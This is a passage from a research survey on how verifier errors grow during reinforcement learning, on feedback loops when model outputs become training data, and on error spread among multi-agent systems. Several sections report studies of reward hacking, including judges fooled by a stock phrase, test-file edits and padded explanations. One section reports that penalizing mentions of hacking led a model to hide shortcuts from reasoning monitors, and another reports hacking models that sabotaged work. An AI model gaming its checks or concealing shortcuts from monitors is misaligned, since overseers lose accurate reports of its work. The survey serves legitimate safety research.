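Inheritance in this sense does some harm. In the example, wrong answers of all kinds fall from 70% to 25% of the output, but wrong answers that the checker accepts rise from 10% to 25%.

Real training differs from the filter because it adjusts parameters in small steps, and the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 77 as the answer to 6 × 7. Reinforcing 77 there also makes it more likely on 6 × 8. If the verifier rejects 77 on 6 × 8, training on that problem makes 77 less likely on both. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, sharing parameters makes 77 more likely roughly when the fraction of the model's 77s that the verifier accepts is larger than the model's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so training can amplify an error early and suppress it later.

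Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on the 64 products of the numbers from 2 to 9. There were only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the exact probability of each. The verifier accepted one wrong answer on every problem, which kept its error rate fixed, while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, the network was right 44% of the time, and about 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong.

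When each problem had its own wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, that share averaged 16.0% and accuracy reached 84.0%. The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% could be chance, since the ten runs varied widely and their median was 11%.

These results used the smallest step size that nearly maximized the verifier's score. With steps three times as large, the wrong share rose by 60 points when all the problems had the same wrong answer, increasing in all ten runs, but it still fell when each problem had its own wrong answer. With the largest steps, it rose in both cases. Sharing a wrong answer across more problems consistently made the outcome worse, but whether the wrong share rose or fell depended on the step size.

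Li and colleagues then gave every problem its own copy of the network, so that training on one problem could not affect the others. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered. Even when all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

### Two repairs that remove the same number of errors

In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on every problem, one shared by all 64 problems and one unique to each. Li and colleagues compared two repairs. One made the verifier reject the shared wrong answer, and the other made it reject all the unique ones. Each repair removed 64 errors, so the two were equal by error count.

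With the smaller step size, the network reached 98.7% accuracy after the common error was gone and 90.9% after the particular errors were gone. With steps three times as large, the gap averaged 38 points (95% interval: 22 to 55). The verifier's score was at least 97.3% in every case, so developers who watched only that score would have missed the difference. Networks with separate parameters had a gap of 6 points, which suggests that sharing parameters accounted for most of the other 32 points.

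The study's network had about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers deliberately introduced its errors. Li and colleagues offer their result only as a possible explanation for the disagreement over language models. Flaws in software tests usually differ from task to task, whereas a trick such as editing the test file works on every task.

Other evidence in the survey fits this explanation. When a model trained on weak tests for short programs, its training score rose 8.4 points more than its true accuracy would justify, but its accuracy on stronger tests barely changed, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The effect was far worse with a judge that accepted "Thought Process:" on any problem, as 94% of the trained model's outputs became that phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Egashira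 and colleagues' "python" also worked on every problem. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has measured what share of the problems each error affected.

### Training against rubrics

For open-ended questions, developers often replace the answer key with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the main side effects". A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different developers graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

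Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and the stronger judge on 92%, so a modest difference in accuracy led to a large difference in how much new credit was wrong.

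Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. The proportions of these mistakes stayed similar throughout training, so the model was exploiting the same kinds of mistakes more rather than finding new ones.

The rubrics had a separate problem that the stronger judge did not solve. On the medical questions, panel members preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the *untrained* model's answers for 78% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Even a perfect judge would have rewarded the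 padding, because the rubric gave credit for it. The panel members were themselves language models, so they may share blind spots with the judges.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues tested padding in a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. Their model explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that decided it. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, so a program could find every minimal set of features that was enough to determine each decision. The true score rewarded explanations for naming the deciding features and leaving out the rest.

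The researchers degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, or how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The table shows results for some of the verifiers. The model's true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731. Where a table row lists two scores, they come from two random seeds.

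| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Checks only that deciding features are named | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

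One verifier checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowered its score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when three were enough. On new rules, this verifier's average score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only the decision. Almost every answer stated the decision correctly, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

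Training against the verifier that misread features at random also left the model worse than it started, which the formula for J would not predict. That formula applies to right-or-wrong verdicts, but this score combines judgments about ten features, and the noise changed about 80% of the scores.

Two further measurements helped predict the damage: whether the verifier overrates or underrates explanations on average, and the share of training steps in which the answers in a group receive different scores. For the same selection error and share of such steps, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.09 slightly underrated explanations and did no measurable harm.

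When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and another model, the verifier that rewarded padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, and in seven the drop was larger than chance would easily explain. The drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference and ruled out most of them. An audit of this kind may therefore identify a dangerous verifier without predicting how much harm it will do.

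This seems more hopeful than Egashira and colleagues' finding that error rates predict little. Selection error is more informative because it measures whether the verifier ranks answers correctly. But the auditors had deliberately included padded explanations in their test set, and a model in training may find tricks that nobody thought to test.

### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

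Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that hacking cannot, in general, be detected from the training run's answers and scores alone. Two cases can have the same verifier and training program even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The program receives only the verdicts, so both cases produce the same record, and no analysis of that record alone can tell them apart. For the same reason, no correction that uses only this record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted wrong answers without sometimes reducing right ones.

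The proof concerns guarantees. A developer who notices a model answering every question with "Thought Process:" knows that something is wrong, but that knowledge about correctness didn't come from the verifier.

Moya and colleagues also analyse when the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows. Wrong answers contribute to this growth because the more of them the model produces, the more reinforcement they receive. In a small simulated task, correctness rose steadily when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

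The researchers then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers were accepted and 2.2% were correct. The researchers then independently audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct each training step. The correction makes the wrong answers found in the audits less likely, but leaves out any part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every right answer, any drop in accepted wrong answers is then matched by an equal rise in right ones. The model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were.

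### Other training-time remedies

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. Both this method and audits need a trusted source of correct verdicts, which costs more than the verifier developers were using to save money.

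A better verifier is the more common remedy, but Gupta and Joshi found that its benefits in training are often small. One verifier classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based program, yet the model trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher. Using a small language model to recheck answers that the rule-based program rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

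Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false acceptances during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had caused. But a new search found other tricks that worked on the improved judges 9–31% of the time. Repairing weak software tests can take less work. An audit of 16 programs per task identified the tests most likely to reward wrong code, and fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem.

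If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the training signal to compensate. One such correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected right answers in certain formats. The method failed when the answer key contained mistakes that the model tended to make, and nobody has tested it against errors that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against all the main kinds of error.

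A stricter verifier makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, which usually do less damage in these experiments. False rejections can still limit what a model learns. Correcting those of a rule-based verifier raised one model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5, and a model cannot learn a subject if the verifier rejects every answer on it.

A KL penalty can limit hacking by keeping the model close to its original behavior, including its original mistakes. In Li and colleagues' experiment where each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it preserved errors that ordinary training had been removing. The penalty may also make hacking harder to notice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on open models that learned to hack under a KL penalty while their written reasoning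 described an honest attempt at the problem.

Stopping early avoids some of the damage if developers can tell when to stop. With the weak rubric judge, the medical model's score on an independent test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that doesn't require an outside judge. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

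Other remedies are meant to stop hacking from changing a model's behavior elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors in other tests. Preventing the hacking helped, as did more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. In a reproduction with open models, the models hacked consistently but showed the wider misbehavior only in some tests.

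### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of hacking. A training run at Google suggests that putting training pressure on this reasoning, such as by penalizing a model whenever it mentions a shortcut, can hide shortcuts instead of preventing them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analyzed the run to estimate how training affects written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where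 the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run.

If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. This is probably because pressure on the reasoning can discourage only the shortcuts the reasoning mentions, so a model can avoid this pressure by leaving them out. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed at least 11.2% of them at the start and 36.4% at the end.

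## Feedback loops when outputs become training data

Reinforcement learning can amplify an error within a single training run. Errors can also build up from one version of a system to the next, because developers often train the new version on data the old one helped produce. For example, a ranker learns from clicks on posts it placed in people's feeds, and a language model learns from web pages earlier models wrote. Such feedback loops can make a small error much larger, even if each round adds little.

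### The gain of a loop

In the simplest model, each round of retraining adds some fresh error and carries over a fixed multiple of the existing error, called the gain:

next round's error = fresh error + gain × current error

If the gain is below 1, the error settles at fresh error ÷ (1 − gain). With a fresh error of 0.1% and a gain of 0.8, the first version has an error of 0.1%, the second 0.18% and the third 0.244%. Later versions approach 0.5%, five times the fresh error. If the gain is 1 or more, the error keeps growing.

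| Gain | Error after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.34% | 0.45% | 0.49% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | – |
| 1.2 | 0.74% | 2.6% | 19% | – |

The model is only realistic while errors are rare, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

When a system's outputs become training data, the gain is the factor by which an existing error is multiplied in each round of training. If a new model reproduces the errors in its training data at the same rate, the gain equals the share of that data that comes from the system's own outputs, times the factor by which selection amplifies errors in those outputs. Suppose 80% of the training data are earlier outputs. With neutral selection, the gain is 0.8. If selection makes bad items 1.5 times as common, the gain is 1.2 and the error grows with each round.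 Independent data and filters that remove errors lower the gain. Models that exaggerate patterns in their training data raise the final error further.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a similar limit for models that label some of their own future training data. Each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. If each new model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most *δ*, the total added bias never exceeds *δ*(*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*. When the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is 5*δ*, which matches the fivefold limit for a gain of 0.8.

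The size of *δ* depends on how the model chooses its labels. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label will call everyone a nurse, and the next training set will contain even more nurses. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time will keep the proportions the same.

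Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound with small models. They first trained an image classifier on a set in which half the pictures showed dogs. The model then labelled 80% of new examples, and the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. The classifier also became more accurate as the dataset grew, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

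Gender labels were much less stable. In pictures of activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model labelled 90% as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. Even when humans labelled half of the new examples, the figure reached 95%. The bound set no limit here, because adding five times the initial error of 20 points to the true share of 70% gives 170%, which is more than the maximum possible share of 100%.

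### A ranker retrained on its own clicks

Knott and colleagues describe how this loop works in a feed:

1. The ranker predicts what a user will engage with and fills the feed accordingly.
2. The user chooses mostly from the posts in the feed.
3. The platform records those choices.
4. Engineers retrain the ranker on the record, and the new version gives the user more of the same.

A post's position can distort the click data. Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and one in ten people who notice either post clicks on it. If everyone notices the first post but only half notice the second, the click rates are 10% and 5%. A ranker trained on these rates would rate the first post twice as appealing and keep it at the top.

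Retraining corrects some errors but not others. If the ranker overrates a dull post, it shows the post to many people, few of them click, and the next version lowers the score. If it underrates a good post, hardly anyone sees the post, so there are too few clicks to correct the score. If a harmful post is engaging, the ranker's high engagement prediction is accurate and each round of clicks confirms it, so retraining on clicks alone won't push the post down.

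The usual countermeasure is exploration, or showing some items that the ranker has little basis for scoring. One simple method is to show a random item a small, fixed fraction of the time. Clicks on these items give engineers data about posts the ranker would otherwise have hidden. Exploration improves the engagement predictions, but it can't supply the missing information about harm.

Knott and colleagues treat this loop as a reason for concern rather than proof of harm. In their 2021 review, some studies found significant harmful effects of recommender systems, while others found small effects or none. Nearly all the researchers worked outside the platforms and could not run the experiments needed to establish cause. Taori and Hashimoto cite work showing that recommenders optimized strictly for accuracy can serve minority groups so poorly that they stop using the platform. Their clicks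 then disappear from later training data, which could make the ranker serve them even worse.

### Users whose tastes change

A recommender can contribute to harm even if its filter is perfect. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, modelled a recommender that never suggests anything harmful. At each step the user either accepts a recommendation or finds something independently, and the independent choice may be harmful. The chance of a harmful choice is therefore

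chance that the user rejects the recommendations × harmful share of independent choices

If users' tastes never change, the recommendations most likely to be clicked also minimize harm, because each click replaces a choice the user would have made independently. But in the full model, everything a user consumes shifts their taste toward similar items. A violent film just mild enough to pass the filter may get clicked and later make more extreme films more appealing to the user.

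Chee and colleagues simulated this with 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres. They estimated the users' initial tastes from real ratings and counted a film as harmful if any category in its parental guide, such as violence or profanity, was rated "severe". The table shows the long-run results for science fiction.

| Basis for recommendations | User accepts the recommendation | User chooses a harmful film |
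|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| User's original taste | 74.9% | 5.4% |
| Taste as it will develop | 81.2% | 3.7% |

Ignoring changes in taste led to almost 50% more harmful choices than planning for them (5.4% against 3.7%). In the other genres, the increase was between 17% and 38%. The paper's larger figure, an improvement of up to 77%, compares the best method with random recommendations.

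The recommendations seem to have done little to create a taste for harmful films. When users rejected a recommendation and chose for themselves, they picked a harmful film about 20–22% of the time under all three methods (the chance of a harmful choice divided by the chance of rejecting the recommendation). Most of the benefit of planning ahead came from users accepting recommendations more often. The study shows that a perfect filter does not guarantee the least harm, but because the users' reactions were simulated, it does not show how large the effect is on a real platform.

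### Creators who copy what ranks well

Creators also adapt to the ranker, as the studies Törnberg cites describe. In the running example with the more engaging misses, 1% of all posts are harmful, compared with 4.8% of the posts shown in the feed, which score above 3. Suppose 10% of new posts copy what appears in the feed, and 1% of the rest are still harmful. The gain is then about 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.48, and the harmful share settles at about 1.7% of new posts and about 8% of the feed.

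If 20% of new posts copy the feed, the gain starts at 0.96. The harmful share then settles at about 4.9% of posts and 20% of the feed. It doesn't go higher because the ranker's amplification factor falls as harmful posts become more common. These copying rates are invented, but they show how moderate imitation could matter more than the filter's original miss rate.

A language-model agent can adapt in this way without retraining, because its prompt can carry the effect of one round into the next. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose task was to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent received its earlier tweets in its prompt and revised them, which made them more engaging but also more toxic.

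### A filter retrained only on flagged items

Suppose human reviewers label only the posts that a harm filter stops, and engineers retrain the filter on those labels. On the first day of the running example, reviewers label 900 harmful posts and 990 benign ones. These labels can help the filter reject fewer benign posts, but nobody labels the 100 harmful posts that it missed. If engineers use the posts that the filter let through as examples of benign content, those 100 posts enter the training data labeled benign, and the next filter may miss more posts like them.

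The same gap distorts evaluation, because harmful posts that nobody finds don't count as misses. If users report 20 of the 100 missed posts and nobody finds the rest, the measured miss rate is 20 out of 920, or 2.2%, when the true rate is 10%. Audiences that enjoy the harmful content may also be the least likely to report it.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known analysis of this kind of selective data, models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of all recorded crimes, and any crime the officer discovers there adds to its record, so more visits lead to more records and then to more visits. If the areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the area with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends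 on chance and on the initial records, so the records never come to reflect the equal rates.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues applied their model to drug-crime estimates for two districts of Oakland, where a correct split would send 56.7% of patrols to the first district. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent all patrols there. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula gives about 60%. That figure assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both districts, which is often false.

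The study proposes discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily the police patrol an area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. In simulations, this brought the split of patrols close to the true crime rates. The study did not test the remedy on a working police force.

The remedy does not transfer directly to a harm filter because it reweights observations, and reviewers never see the posts that the filter passes. They would first have to label a random sample of those posts. In the running example, only one in 981 of them is harmful, so finding ten misses would take almost 10,000 labels. That much labeling makes it tempting to rely on flagged items alone.

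### Generative models trained on earlier outputs

When a generative model trains on samples from its predecessor, rare content can vanish by chance. If a sentence pattern makes up one in a million outputs, a sample of a million outputs has about a 37% chance of containing none. A model that exactly reproduces a sample without the pattern will never produce it again. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls the resulting degradation model collapse. It begins with the loss of rare content and can end with a model whose outputs bear little resemblance to the original data.

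"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and each later generation was fine-tuned on text written by the previous one. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34 on real articles. With no original data kept, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

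A reply soon disputed the assumption that new data replace old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding the new outputs to everything collected before. For linear regression they could calculate the result exactly:

- **Replacing the data:** the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the first round's error, as with a gain of 1.
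- **Accumulating the data:** the error after *n* rounds is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) times the first round's error, which never exceeds 1.65 times.

Accumulation helps because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set, so their contribution to the squared error shrinks by a factor of *i*². Language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on children's stories, likewise got worse when new data replaced the old but not when the data accumulated. Image autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct pictures, still got worse with accumulated data, though much more slowly.

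Later theory seems to disagree about whether mixing in real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even when the *real* share shrinks toward zero. It also constructed artificial cases, without those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

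Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed data with the same amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing. A loop with a gain of 0.5 would fail the first test and pass the second, since its error doubles and then stops growing. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off, which one team called collapse and another did not.

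Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume developers delete all their old data, which leading developers don't do. Schaeffer and one co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so their verdict is not neutral, but the assumption does affect both the theoretical and experimental results. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare content a real threat. A model can get worse at a minority dialect, for example, while its average error stays low.

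### Training on selected outputs

The experiments above used outputs without selecting the best ones, but people usually share the outputs they like. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. One public training dataset consists of these chosen pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, showed that training on such choices amounts to optimizing for what users prefer, even if the developers never define a reward. If users choose among many candidates, then after *t* rounds

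new probability of an output ∝ original probability × e^(*t* × reward)

This is the same formula as for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/*t*, so each round of selection has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Suppose 0.1% of a model's pictures have a flaw that users find slightly attractive, which adds 0.5 to their reward. Against three ordinary pictures, a flawed one wins 35% of the time instead of 25%, so the flaw becomes about 1.42 times as common each round. After 10 rounds it appears in about 3% of pictures, and after 20 in more than half. Real data can stop this growth. If half of each training set is real and 0.1% of the real pictures have the flaw, the growth factor falls to 0.71 and the flaw settles at about 0.17%. The factor stays below 1 as long as selected outputs make up less than about 70% of the training set.

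Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal classes. When they kept the pictures that a classifier was most confident about, the classes became increasingly unequal over ten rounds because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The selection rule itself was not based on class. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

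The more recent *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who chose among a model's pictures and whose preferences moved slightly toward the model's average output. When the users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the pictures in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of the training data was real, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases.

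Changing tastes probably contributed little to this takeover. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so their original preferences still carried more than 80% of the weight after 20 rounds. Varying this rate mainly changed how fast preferences drifted, and one class still took over. The paper also proves that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome whatever the starting point. But at the experiment's settings, its formula guarantees this only if fewer than about one training example in ten billion is synthetic. The experiments were stable at one in ten, so the formula is far too strict to use as a practical limit.

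The choice of real data also matters. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four rare classes to make up at least 8% of the output. An equal mix of real pictures did not achieve this when it made up half the training data, but a mix weighted toward the rare classes did when it made up a third. The weighted mix cost slightly more because rare pictures were more expensive to collect.

Real data may not always be necessary. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting outputs by several different reward functions can, under certain conditions, preserve diversity without real data. The model then divides its output among the kinds that different groups prefer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites a 2025 result that selection by a verifier can prevent collapse even when the generator is imperfect. In terms of the gain,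 a verifier helps if it removes errors faster than each round adds them.

These results depend on who does the selecting. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers manipulated the choices to steer the model away from what users wanted. Adding real data pulled the outputs back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

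## Errors passed between language-model agents

Errors can also pass from one model to another within a single task, without retraining. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, calling tools such as web search and reading the results. Developers often connect several agents so that each does part of a job, and one agent's false statement then becomes part of another's prompt.

### One false date in four arrangements

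Suppose a team of agents is writing a report on a bridge that opened in 1923, and one agent misreads a source and writes 1932.

In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. Suppose a researcher agent puts the wrong date for a bridge, 1932, in its notes. A writer agent copies the date into the draft, and an editor agent polishes the sentence. If the writer and editor see only the text handed to them, they can catch the mistake only if they already have information about the bridge. The researcher is a generator of errors. The writer and editor can act as filters by removing or correcting the date, but they are also generators because they can add their own mistakes.

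Independent workers each answer the whole question without seeing one another's work, and a final step pools their answers. The pooling method determines whether an error becomes more or less likely than with one worker. Suppose each of three workers independently writes the wrong date, 1932, in 20% of cases. If the final step copies everyone's findings into the report, the wrong date appears 49% of the time. If it takes a majority vote, the report is wrong about 10% of the time.

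A central coordinator, or orchestrator, divides up the task, reads the workers' results and writes the final answer. It can filter out an error if it detects that two workers reported different dates and has them check. If only one worker looked up the date, there is no second result to compare, and the coordinator may repeat a wrong date in its next instructions to every worker.

In peer discussion, all the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They can challenge the incorrect date, 1932, but they can also persuade an agent that had the right date to change it.

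Errors spread by copying in a chain of agents, or when a coordinator merges its workers' findings into one text, since neither system contains an optimizer. A coordinator that scores several drafts and keeps the best one is an optimizer, as is a loop that rewrites a draft to raise a reviewer's score. A vote is also an optimizer because it selects the answer that the most agents give, so it favors mistakes that many agents share. If three workers were each wrong 20% of the time and always made the same mistakes, as language-model judges often do, their vote would also be wrong 20% of the time.

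### What the figures of 17 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Other writers often repeat these figures, but the figures do not mean that such systems give wrong answers 17 or 4 times as often as a single agent.

The study tested 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, software repair and crafting items in the game Minecraft. The study compared a single agent with teams of independent workers, teams led by a coordinator, teams that used peer discussion, and a hybrid that had a coordinator and some peer discussion. It did not test chains of agents. Each team had three workers, and the researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and matched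 the total reasoning budget.

The current version of the paper calls the two figures "trace-level". Kim and colleagues derived them from the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did, with a single agent set at 1.0. The figures measure how errors grow within these logs, not how often the team fails a task. An earlier version, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks, defined error amplification as the probability of failure relative to a single agent. That definition probably explains why the figures are commonly misread as measuring how often teams fail, including in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*.

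The paper's own success rates rule out that reading. A single agent failed an average of 53% of the tasks in the original four benchmarks, so no team could have failed more than 1.9 times as often. The table compares the trace-level figures with the failure ratios implied by the success rates.

| Arrangement | Trace-level figure | Failures relative to a single agent, four benchmarks | Financial analysis only | Minecraft only |
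|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | 17.2 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| Peer discussion | 7.8 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.66 |

On average, independent workers failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other arrangements made almost no difference. But these averages combine large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Every kind of team beat the single agent at financial analysis, where agents can research a company's revenue, costs and market separately. They all did worse at crafting, which requires steps in a strict order because each step changes the inventory that the next depends on.

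Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors. Arrangements in which agents checked one another's work had 22.7% fewer errors on average than a single agent, while independent workers had 4.6% more. The final step merged the independent workers' outputs without cross-checking them, so their result provides little evidence about voting. In a regression across all the configurations, the trace-level figure had no significant effect of its own on performance.

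Coordination also creates new kinds of errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 1.8% with a coordinator and 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid.

The effect of working independently also varies by model. With GPT-5.2, independent workers solved 35% of the tasks on the web-research benchmark, while a single agent solved 45%. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, independent workers solved 40% and a single agent solved 36%.

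### How far a planted statement spreads

How fast a statement spreads depends on which agents read which. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a random codeword to one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The codeword reached 100% of agents in a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with all the others. It reached 98% in a mesh, where every agent reads every other agent, and 92% in a chain.

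The researchers fitted a model borrowed from the study of contagion. Suppose each neighbor that carries the codeword passes it on with probability *β* in a round, independently of the other neighbors. If an agent has *k* such neighbors, then

chance of picking up the codeword = 1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

The best fit for *β* was 0.92 in the chain but 0.37 in the mesh. By this formula, an agent in the mesh still has an 84% chance of picking up the codeword once all four of its neighbors carry it, because repeated exposure makes up for the lower chance of transmission.

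Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six widely used agent frameworks. The notice spread step by step when agents were connected in a chain. It reached most agents in a star network once the central agent adopted it, and almost all agents in a mesh within three steps. It reached every agent in every trial in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% of agents in the sixth. Some of the teams included an agent assigned to review the others' work.

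These curves show how far text spreads when agents have little reason to reject it. A codeword is neither true nor false, and the outdated notice was in the first agent's system instructions, which models normally follow. A correct statement would spread just as far through the same channels, so wide coverage alone doesn't show that an arrangement spreads errors more readily than correct statements.

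### A chain with fewer unsupported claims

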